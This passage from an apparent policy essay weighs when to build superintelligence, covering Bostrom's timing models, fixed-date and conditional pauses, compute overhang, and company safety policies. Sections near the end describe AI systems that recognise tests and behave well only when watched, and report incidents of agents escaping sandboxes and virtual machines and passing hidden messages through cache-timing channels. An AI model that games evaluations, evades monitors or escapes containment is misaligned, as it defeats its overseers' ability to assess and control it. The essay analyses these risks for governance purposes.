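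In the model, hurrying brings the launch forward by nine years and adds about two percentage points of launch risk. That is worthwhile for people who might otherwise die in those nine years, but not for someone who counts only existential risk, because waiting nine years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds less than one point.

The model also puts all the danger at the moment of deployment. If a system could escape during testing, the period of fastest safety progress would be dangerous too, and there would be less reason to hurry towards it. A company that paused alone for 1.3 years would also lose its lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months at most.

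A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would mean fewer deaths during a pause, so existing people could want a longer one. Suppose the system exists today with a launch risk of 50 per cent, and other research has already cut death rates as far as superintelligence would. The best pause then goes from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 if the discount rate is also halved. Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a variation on the main model. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the main analysis should give it a probability, because it is the obvious other way to save the same lives. This seems right, at least for waits of decades. In reply to a similar point, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but noted that progress has been slow.

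### Old and young, sick and poor

Using an average life expectancy of 40 years obscures conflicts of interest between people with more and less time left to live. In the basic model, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years left should accept a launch if the risk is no higher than 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent. If launch risk were 20 per cent today, the older person would want the launch now and the younger one would want to wait about four years. A young person with a fatal illness is in the same position as the older person.

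According to Bostrom, people whose lives are hard have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many theories of social welfare also give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because many of the worst off are old or sick and cannot wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their youth does not seem to be a reason to wait.

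This argument assumes that the poor would receive the new treatments. Bostrom leaves aside who would gain most from superintelligence, but that question is hard to separate from the question of when to launch. If treatment reached the rich first, a poor person would bear the same launch risk for a smaller or later benefit. Someone who could expect only 20 extra years should prefer never launching to launching now if the launch risk is above 33 per cent.

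Bostrom also considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, a launch would risk most of the lives of the young for little benefit to the old, and the best delay would be significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people who seem to have had enough of life may instead have had enough of illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

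People care about their families as well as themselves. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Would longer lives justify the gamble?

Bostrom notes that the launch risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applied this to a deal that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. In the go/no-go model, this deal is worth exactly as much as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Nearly everyone would find the deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the launch is worse, because the deal leaves survivors who can have children.

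Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model leaves out much that matters, and that his later models include some of it. He added that actively killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that egalitarians would object that the deal leaves some people dead and gives others very long lives. The commenter answered that the problem remains at lower risks. For example, if launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the world launches at a risk of 32 per cent under the basic model.

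Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is weak here, because launching a superintelligence is also an act. This objection doesn't change his arithmetic, since a gamble can still raise everyone's life expectancy. But it shows that raising everyone's life expectancy doesn't by itself give anyone the right to take the gamble for them.

That right is the main concern of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead!* He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He also thinks most people don't want what the model assumes they want, and would probably find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years. He sees overruling them in the name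 of their real interests as a kind of paternalism, which he doesn't always oppose but does in this case.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Kulveit wrote that, in the model's version of the surgery comparison, a social planner decides when to operate and the patient's own preferences play no part. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision can still want an analysis of the risks first, regardless of who ought to decide about AI. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't support a company that uses the result to justify launching without asking anyone.

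Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions other people will act on. The paper does say it supports no particular policy. But it also says, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, and Bostrom conceded on the forum that people might quote it misleadingly.

Häggström's most alarming example is a recommendation to launch immediately at a risk of 95 per cent. The basic model recommends this only when safety doesn't improve, so waiting gains nothing. If launch risk fell by even 0.1 per cent a year, the same model would recommend waiting almost 17 years. With no safety progress but a 3 per cent discount rate, the recommendation is never to launch.

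### Leaving out future people

Unlike a failed surgery, which kills one patient, a failed launch of superintelligence would also kill the patient's children and prevent every later generation. One critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that, in practice, voters and governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

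Another commenter doubted that most people care enough about the distant future for this to matter. The commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Birth rates are poor evidence, since someone can have no children and still not want humanity to end.

A modest concern for future people greatly changes the best launch date. A commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a launch risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the delay increased from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. The calculation doesn't establish that people would make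 this sacrifice, but it does show that a preference for launching within months depends on giving future people almost no weight, even if Bostrom's high death rate is right.

The same commenter found a misprint in Bostrom's table of delays. For a launch risk of 95 per cent and safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 31.4 years, not the 14.3 printed in the table.

### Does the launch date keep moving?

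Another objection on the forum was that the world would never reach the launch date. Suppose the best delay today is three years. Next year, the people then alive will still have about 40 years left on average, so a new calculation would seem to give three years again, and the same would happen every year after.

In the basic model, waiting does not push back the best launch date, because launch risk falls during the wait. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. Five years later, the risk is 29.5 per cent and the best remaining delay is 4.4 years, which gives the same launch date.

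The objection has some force against the version with risk aversion. In that version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50 per cent, and the risk at launch is then 20.6 per cent. But the same table gives a further delay of 1.1 years to anyone who starts from a risk of 20 per cent. The original calculation counts the 8.4 years people have lived while waiting, which makes dying in a failed launch a smaller loss. A new calculation at the launch date ignores those years, so people become more cautious again.

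If safety progress is very slow, the launch date could keep moving back for a very long time. If launch risk is 50 per cent and falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.9 years. The risk is then still 49.9 per cent, and a new calculation gives a further delay of almost 1.9 years. A planner who kept counting the years since the first calculation would stick to the original date, but a newly elected government would have little reason to count them.

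## Delay until a fixed date

A date written into a law or treaty does not change when a new government reassesses the delay. Proposals for timed delays range from two weeks to twenty years, but few name a day on which the delay must end.

### From two weeks to twenty years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the shortest delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a markedly more capable new model to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. These waiting periods are timed delays in the strict sense unless somebody extends them. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called them "too fast" and said that nothing in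 the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if it needed to. When the delay ends therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

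The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols. The letter also said that laboratories should not develop powerful systems until people were confident the risks were manageable, but it gave no way to tell when that was.

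More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". When the six months ended, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that the extra time from a pause in 2023 would have been wasted. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Belrose used much the same argument against pausing at all. Amodei, however, thinks the right time has now come, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes that "an extra year or two"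 before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

That phrase is an estimate of how much time would help, not a reference to a two-year ban. Under Amodei's plan, training would continue slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

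The heads of rival companies liked the idea better than did the two governments that matter most, those of the US and China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That description has some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

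The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A Narrow Path* proposes a stricter plan, in which countries immediately adopt laws that stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. If properly carried out, these measures should prevent superintelligence for 20 years. New international institutions would keep the measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, and work on powerful AI that stays under human control would come last. The 20-year figure describes how strong the measures need to be, and the plan doesn't depend on their ending after 20 years. Even Goertzel's 200-year term for the AI Nanny is closer to a fixed end date.

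Other proposals from late 2026 would end the delay when a condition is met rather than on a set date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits that would hold until researchers reach a safety milestone, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A bill in the US Congress would pause advanced development until a new government department has its rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

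### Why name a date?

A fixed date is easy to agree on because the parties don't have to settle the hardest question, which is what would make superintelligence safe. Two governments that disagree about this can still sign a treaty that runs until 1 January 2030. They don't need a committee to decide when it ends, and neither can accuse the other of manipulating the criteria for ending it. They would still have to check that nobody was cheating before that date.

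A fixed date also limits how many people could die because of the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-month delay could mean at most about 31 million deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, and that many only if the new medicine would have reached everyone immediately. That is an enormous number, but a government can weigh it against the expected fall in launch risk, which it couldn't do for a delay of unknown length.

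A fixed date most benefits people who fear a permanent ban, because development resumes unless their opponents win a vote to extend the delay. Companies can also keep their staff and borrow money because they know when work will restart. The words "at least" in the 2023 letter weaken that reassurance, because they leave room for the extension these people fear.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can delay without anyone else's consent until they catch up, so the length of the delay depends on the size of its lead. If the developer is three months ahead and stops work, its rivals catch up in three months. If it continues at half speed, they need six months, but by then it has also made three months' worth of progress. Either way, the developer postpones dangerous capabilities by at most three months.

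*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company acting alone can therefore delay for weeks or perhaps a few months before a competitor catches up, which is why Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". If all the US companies slowed together, they could delay for 6 to 12 months, but that would use up their whole lead over China.

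The lead Amodei describes would not usually be long enough for the extra year or two he wants. The United States would also have to slow China down, by restricting its access to chips or by agreement. Securing model weights helps too, because a rival that steals them immediately eliminates the lead.

How much this matters depends on how much safety work remains. The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that getting the risk very low will take many years, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume work as slowly as it could without losing. A talk on a possible treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,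 similarly objects that plans to race ahead of China first leave "only a couple months" to solve every safety problem.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but considers even the standards that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". If he and Lifland are right, using the lead is still better than wasting it, but it can't be the whole plan.

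A lead also improves safety only if somebody uses the time to work on it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter more than the six weeks, because it speeds up safety progress and slows capabilities.

### When the date is wrong

Choosing a fixed date means forecasting when the safety problem will be solved, or how long the world can safely wait. Binder's model gives an idea of the harm a bad forecast could do. Suppose launch risk is 20 per cent and lawmakers expect it to fall by a tenth of its value each year. If background risk is 0.1 per cent, they should set the date 29 years ahead.

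If launch risk in fact falls by only 2 per cent a year, it is still 11 per cent when the ban expires. Waiting another 43 years would have been best, and the early release lowers humanity's chance of success by about 2.4 percentage points. If launch risk falls by 20 per cent a year, the ban lasts 12 years too long, which lowers the chance of success by only about 0.8 points. On these figures, lawmakers who care only about existential risk should choose a date that is too late over one that is too early. People alive today would see it differently, because at current rates about 740 million people would die in those 12 unnecessary years.

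Less can go wrong with a short pause, but there is also less to gain. If safety work steadily cuts launch risk by a tenth each year, six months lowers a 20 per cent risk to 19 per cent. In Bostrom's two-phase model, where safety improves fastest just after a launchable system exists, the same six months would lower it to about 13 per cent. If he is right about that burst, when a short pause starts matters more than whether it lasts five months or seven.

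If companies know in advance when a pause will end, they can also plan for it. During the last months, they can buy chips, prepare data and test designs in training runs small enough to be legal, then all start large runs as soon as the pause ends. Companies that were behind may have used the pause to match the leader's hardware. The race could then be closer than it was before the pause, and no company would have enough of a lead to slow down for safety work and still stay ahead.

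Another worry is that a pause taken too early discredits later ones. If the laboratories had paused for six months, as the 2023 letter asked, and learned little, opponents could now cite that as proof that pausing is useless. This worry is untested because the laboratories never paused. The letter's failure did not end interest in pausing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that society may need the option to gain time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so.

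An early pause might even help by giving people practice at pausing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", so that humanity can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Lifland welcomes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice. A practice pause can be worth doing without making AI safer by itself, but its organisers should say beforehand that it is for practice.

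### How an overhang builds up

A race at expiry would be more dangerous if developers could also make a sudden leap in capability. An overhang makes that possible:

1. A pause forbids training runs larger than the biggest so far.
2. Chip makers keep producing, so the computing power available for a future run grows.
3. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from less computation.
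4. When the pause ends, developers combine the extra chips with the better methods in a single run.

The gains from chips and methods multiply to give the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. After six months the jump is about 2.7-fold (the square root of 7.5), and after two years it is about 56-fold (7.5 squared).

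| What the pause freezes | Jump after six months | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 2.7-fold | 56-fold |
| Large runs and the supply of chips | 1.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Large runs and algorithmic research | 1.6-fold | 6-fold |
| All of these | none | none |

The 2023 letter would have frozen only large training runs. This kind of pause is the easiest to agree on, because it doesn't restrict chip makers or most researchers, and it also builds the largest overhang. Freezing the chip supply would require control over factories, and freezing research would require policing ideas and small experiments. A research freeze could also stop some of the safety work the pause was meant to allow.

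The growth rates are uncertain. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that installed AI computing power grows roughly 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold a year, depending on the period and on whose chips are counted. For algorithms, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of skill at predicting text halves about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement a year. Estimates based on benchmark scores go as high as about 60-fold a year. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year and computing power grew 2.5-fold, a six-month pause would produce a 12-fold jump and a two-year pause a 22,500-fold one.

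Progress probably wouldn't continue at the highest rate during a pause. Newer small models do well on benchmarks partly because developers train them on the output of larger models, and a pause would stop the supply of larger models. Researchers also need big experiments to find out which new methods work at scale.

All these jumps are measured from the last model before the pause. A developer that emerges from a two-year pause with 56 times the effective compute has at most caught up with where it would have been if nobody had paused. But researchers will have missed the intermediate models, on which they could have found new failures while those were still small. A two-year pause may also hardly postpone superintelligence, if it would otherwise have arrived in three years and developers catch up completely.

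The industry has survived a jump larger than 56-fold, but the same jump from a model that already does some AI research might have very different results. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 70 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had used for GPT-3, and its algorithms had also improved. That jump took almost three years, with intermediate models along the way, and GPT-4 could not do AI research.

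Developers would also have trouble making the whole jump on the first day. They would have to get much larger clusters of chips working together, and a big training run takes months. Investors may also buy fewer chips while nobody can use them for large runs. Lawmakers could slow the catch-up further by raising the compute threshold in steps after the pause, say by a factor of three every six months, with tests at each step. Developers would then build the intermediate models that a sudden jump would skip, but the delay would extend past the fixed date.

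The companies' own pauses in 2026 give little direct evidence of what would happen after a pause that bound everybody. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September and said this hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. That may mean a company can't recover all the lost time when it resumes, but OpenAI's rivals kept working, so the result might be different if they had to pause too.

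Lifland's group has modelled the effect of Anthropic's measures, and its results suggest that pausing only training achieves very little. In its model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Waiting periods do better in the same model because they slow the research itself. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the intelligence explosion, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027, applied to every improvement in the models, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These figures are medians of very wide distributions and depend on the generous assumption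 that developers apply the wait to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

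## Delay until conditions are met

Lawmakers can delay the development of superintelligence until specified conditions are met, which doesn't require predicting when it will be safe enough to build. But someone has to define those conditions and judge whether researchers have met them. Most proposals give much more detail about why development should stop than about what would allow it to restart.

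### What starts a delay

A delay can have one condition for starting and a different one for ending. The starting condition, or trigger, is usually a sign of danger, such as an AI system that can break into well-defended computer networks. The exit condition is a sign of safety. It can't simply be that the dangerous capability has gone away, because developers don't forget how to build a system once they have built it, so the delay would never end.

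Either a trigger or an exit condition can be combined with a date. A markedly more capable model would trigger the waiting period that Amodei wants, which would normally end after 60 to 90 days. A ban with only an exit condition could begin next January and last until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe.

People give up little under a triggered delay until the danger appears, so those who think the danger is remote can easily agree to it. But the trigger may go off too late. Testers can measure a dangerous capability only in a system that already exists, and during an intelligence explosion a company might go from safely below a limit to far above it between two rounds of tests. A compute threshold works before training starts, but the amount of compute is a poor predictor of what the finished system will be able to do.

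Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, developers training a system above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of the model, their information security and their internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development only if it judged from them that the risk was unacceptable.

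A trigger also achieves nothing if nobody can stop when it goes off. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for that ability but did not specify what should start or end a delay.

### What would end it

The most direct condition for ending the delay is a technical demonstration that the system is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries provide this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition allows for some risk, and it limits each case to its context, so a case for training a model on isolated computers doesn't cover selling it to the public. The natural judge is a regulator with enough expertise to find flaws in the argument.

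The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. Scientists would judge the first condition, and the public would judge the second, perhaps through a referendum or a vote in parliament, though the statement doesn't specify a method.

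Both conditions leave a lot to settle. If consensus meant 90 per cent of researchers in a survey, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in place, and somebody would have to decide whether employees of AI companies count. Public support is not really a safety condition, since voters might accept that superintelligence was safe and still not want to live with it. This is close to Häggström's view that nobody should build it without most people's consent. As worded, the two conditions are also necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, so it could continue after both were met.

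Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the transition to superintelligence requires more capable humans. Their ban has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they suggest using genetic engineering to produce a team of geniuses who would eventually guide the world through the transition. The reasoning is that today's researchers are unlikely to get superintelligence right on the first attempt, but much cleverer ones might.

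A child engineered as an embryo would need about 25 years to grow up and learn the field, so this delay would last at least a generation even if the engineering worked today. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting 25 years would lower the chance of survival by about 2.5 percentage points. That loss is small if an early launch is almost certain to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Ordinary people could confirm that the new researchers were brilliant, but they would have trouble checking whether those researchers were right about superintelligence.

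The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have described a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what kind of future is worth having before doing anything irreversible. With this as the exit condition, the delay would last until humanity had settled its values. Barnett, who criticizes the idea in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, reports that Ord would include advanced AI among the projects that should wait, and that MacAskill suggested the period might last a million years.

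It is not obvious who should judge whether values have settled. Widespread agreement could mean that people had found the right answer, or that they had silenced everyone who disagreed. The length of the long reflection is also a problem. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. Ord accordingly puts the long reflection after humanity has made itself safe from extinction. Requiring it before building superintelligence makes sense only if humanity can get background risk close to zero without superintelligence.

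The last kind of condition is working institutions. For example, a bill in the US Congress would pause advanced development until a new department has its rules in place. This kind of condition is the easiest to judge, because anyone can check whether a department has issued rules, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without making anyone safer. Bostrom warns that pressure for a pause could lead to "safety theater", meaning rules that add bureaucracy and slow useful products while doing nothing about the real risks. A better condition would test performance, such as whether inspectors can find a large training run that someone has deliberately hidden from them.

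A treaty could require several of these at once. Each added condition makes a premature launch less likely and a permanent ban more likely.

### Launching on evidence

The main argument for tying the delay to a condition rather than a date is that people will learn during the delay. Bostrom models this with a series of safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk of launching at that moment. After each result, the decision-maker updates their estimate of the risk and either launches or keeps working.

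Suppose a system's launch risk is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 80 per cent. Out of 100 systems, 50 of each kind, 45 of the safer ones and 10 of the dangerous ones pass the test. So 10 of the 55 systems that pass are dangerous, and a single pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. A single failure raises it to 89 per cent.

The table shows how this should change the delay for people who want to live as long as possible. It uses Bostrom's earlier formula, with the current death rate of 0.75 per cent a year and safety progress of 10 per cent a year.

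| What the decision-maker knows | Average launch risk today | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the even odds | 45% | 19 years |
| The system passed one test | 23% | 13 years |
| The system passed two tests | 13% | 8 years |
| The system failed one test | 72% | 24 years |
| The risk is certainly 10% | 10% | 5 years |
| The risk is certainly 80% | 80% | 25 years |

Without any tests, the best fixed date is 19 years away. If the true risk is 10 per cent, that is 14 years too long, and almost 900 million people would die in those extra years at current rates. If the true risk is 80 per cent, the date is more than five years too early. Even one crude test moves the launch date in the right direction most of the time.

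Someone who counts only existential risk gains less from a test. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best fixed date is 37 years away. By then launch risk is below 2 per cent in both cases, so even a perfect test would add less than half a percentage point to humanity's chance of success. Evidence helps such a person more when nobody knows how fast safety is improving, as in the earlier example, where a 29-year ban expired with launch risk still at 11 per cent.

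Passing tests doesn't make a system safer. In the example, the system's estimated risk never falls below 10 per cent however many tests it passes, and only safety work can lower it further. Bostrom's full model combines testing with safety work. It starts with seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, and includes a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. Under the best policy, the system launches early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Testing can shorten the average wait or lower the risk at launch.

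The measured benefit in that model is small, partly because, according to Bostrom, the tests are infrequent and insensitive. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually not a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. This is a serious limitation because 20 per cent is far above the level of risk at which launch would occur in most of the models discussed so far.

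### How much proof to ask for

A strict requirement to prove that AI systems are safe could make a ban permanent, and Barnett doubted that developers could ever meet it. The main worry is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. Without an extraordinary breakthrough in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems), Barnett did not expect anyone to prove a system safe within six months, and doubted that decades or even centuries would be enough.

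A condition can instead name an acceptable level of risk, but low levels are hard to establish by testing alone. If tests worked as they do in Bostrom's model and the risk stayed the same, an assessor with no other evidence would need about 300 passes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 per cent. The assessor would need about three million passes to be equally confident that it was below one in a million. A realistic standard therefore has to rely on some understanding of why the system behaves as it does, as well as on its test results.

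People also disagree about which level to choose. In the earlier examples, the right level was about 6 per cent for those who care only about existing people and 0.9 per cent for those who care only about existential risk. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether to launch it. A treaty that requires a system to be "safe" without giving a number leaves the choice of level to the assessor.

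At the other extreme, some conditions are so loose that they delay nothing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". But a developer can meet the documentation requirement by accurately describing a serious danger, whereas a safety case has to conclude that the danger is acceptable.

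### Systems that recognise a test

Bostrom assumes that a system's failure rate on his tests reflects how dangerous it is. But a real system might notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

Suppose the dangerous system in the example recognises half of its tests and always passes those. It now passes 60 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, so a single pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only from 50 to 40 per cent. If it recognises every test, a pass raises that chance to 53 per cent, because the dangerous system always passes and the safer one sometimes fails. Passing more tests of the same kind raises it further.

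According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines say developers should track whether models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds", presumably levels of recognition at which training has to stop. Developers should also withhold a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score it during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that gets higher scores, which would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

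These measures depend heavily on the model's written reasoning staying honest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. Such measures can reveal a model that recognises tests and shows it, but they offer much less assurance about one that gives no sign, which is the kind an exit condition most needs to exclude.

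### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have already tried imposing conditional delays on themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and counts twelve companies with frontier safety policies. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if a model's capabilities reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready, and the pause would last until they were. The first version left the tests for the higher levels to be written later.

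In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of protection. The safeguards for that level were ready in time, so Anthropic released the model with them in place, and the policy required no pause. That is how such a policy should work, and it may have made Anthropic prepare the safeguards sooner.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company with a short lead can't cause much delay by stopping alone. But the new version removes the promise when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to skip precautions.

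METR points out that the policies allow companies to revise them as they learn more about the risks. Revision is necessary because nobody in 2023 could have written good tests for the models of 2026. But it also lets a company loosen a condition when complying with it is about to become expensive.

Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks at its own discretion, nine months after it withdrew its pledge to pause under stated conditions. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

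### How OpenAI's pauses ended

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had clearer triggers. In July, agents OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, the company found preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and putting its largest planned frontier run on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

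Some of OpenAI's conditions for restarting work were easier to check than others. After the break-in, the company had stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and it then reviewed them one at a time. Jobs restarted when they met new security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the network, which an engineer can check. For the largest run, the company wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" but did not say how much. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), ten days after announcing the hold.

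OpenAI also introduced a conditional delay for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. When its monitors flag one, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is unusual among the conditions that companies have set for themselves. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it watches.

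On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. This time it tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and they repeatedly succeeded. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in "almost every one of these services". Some agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others passed messages by manipulating a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model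 training*.

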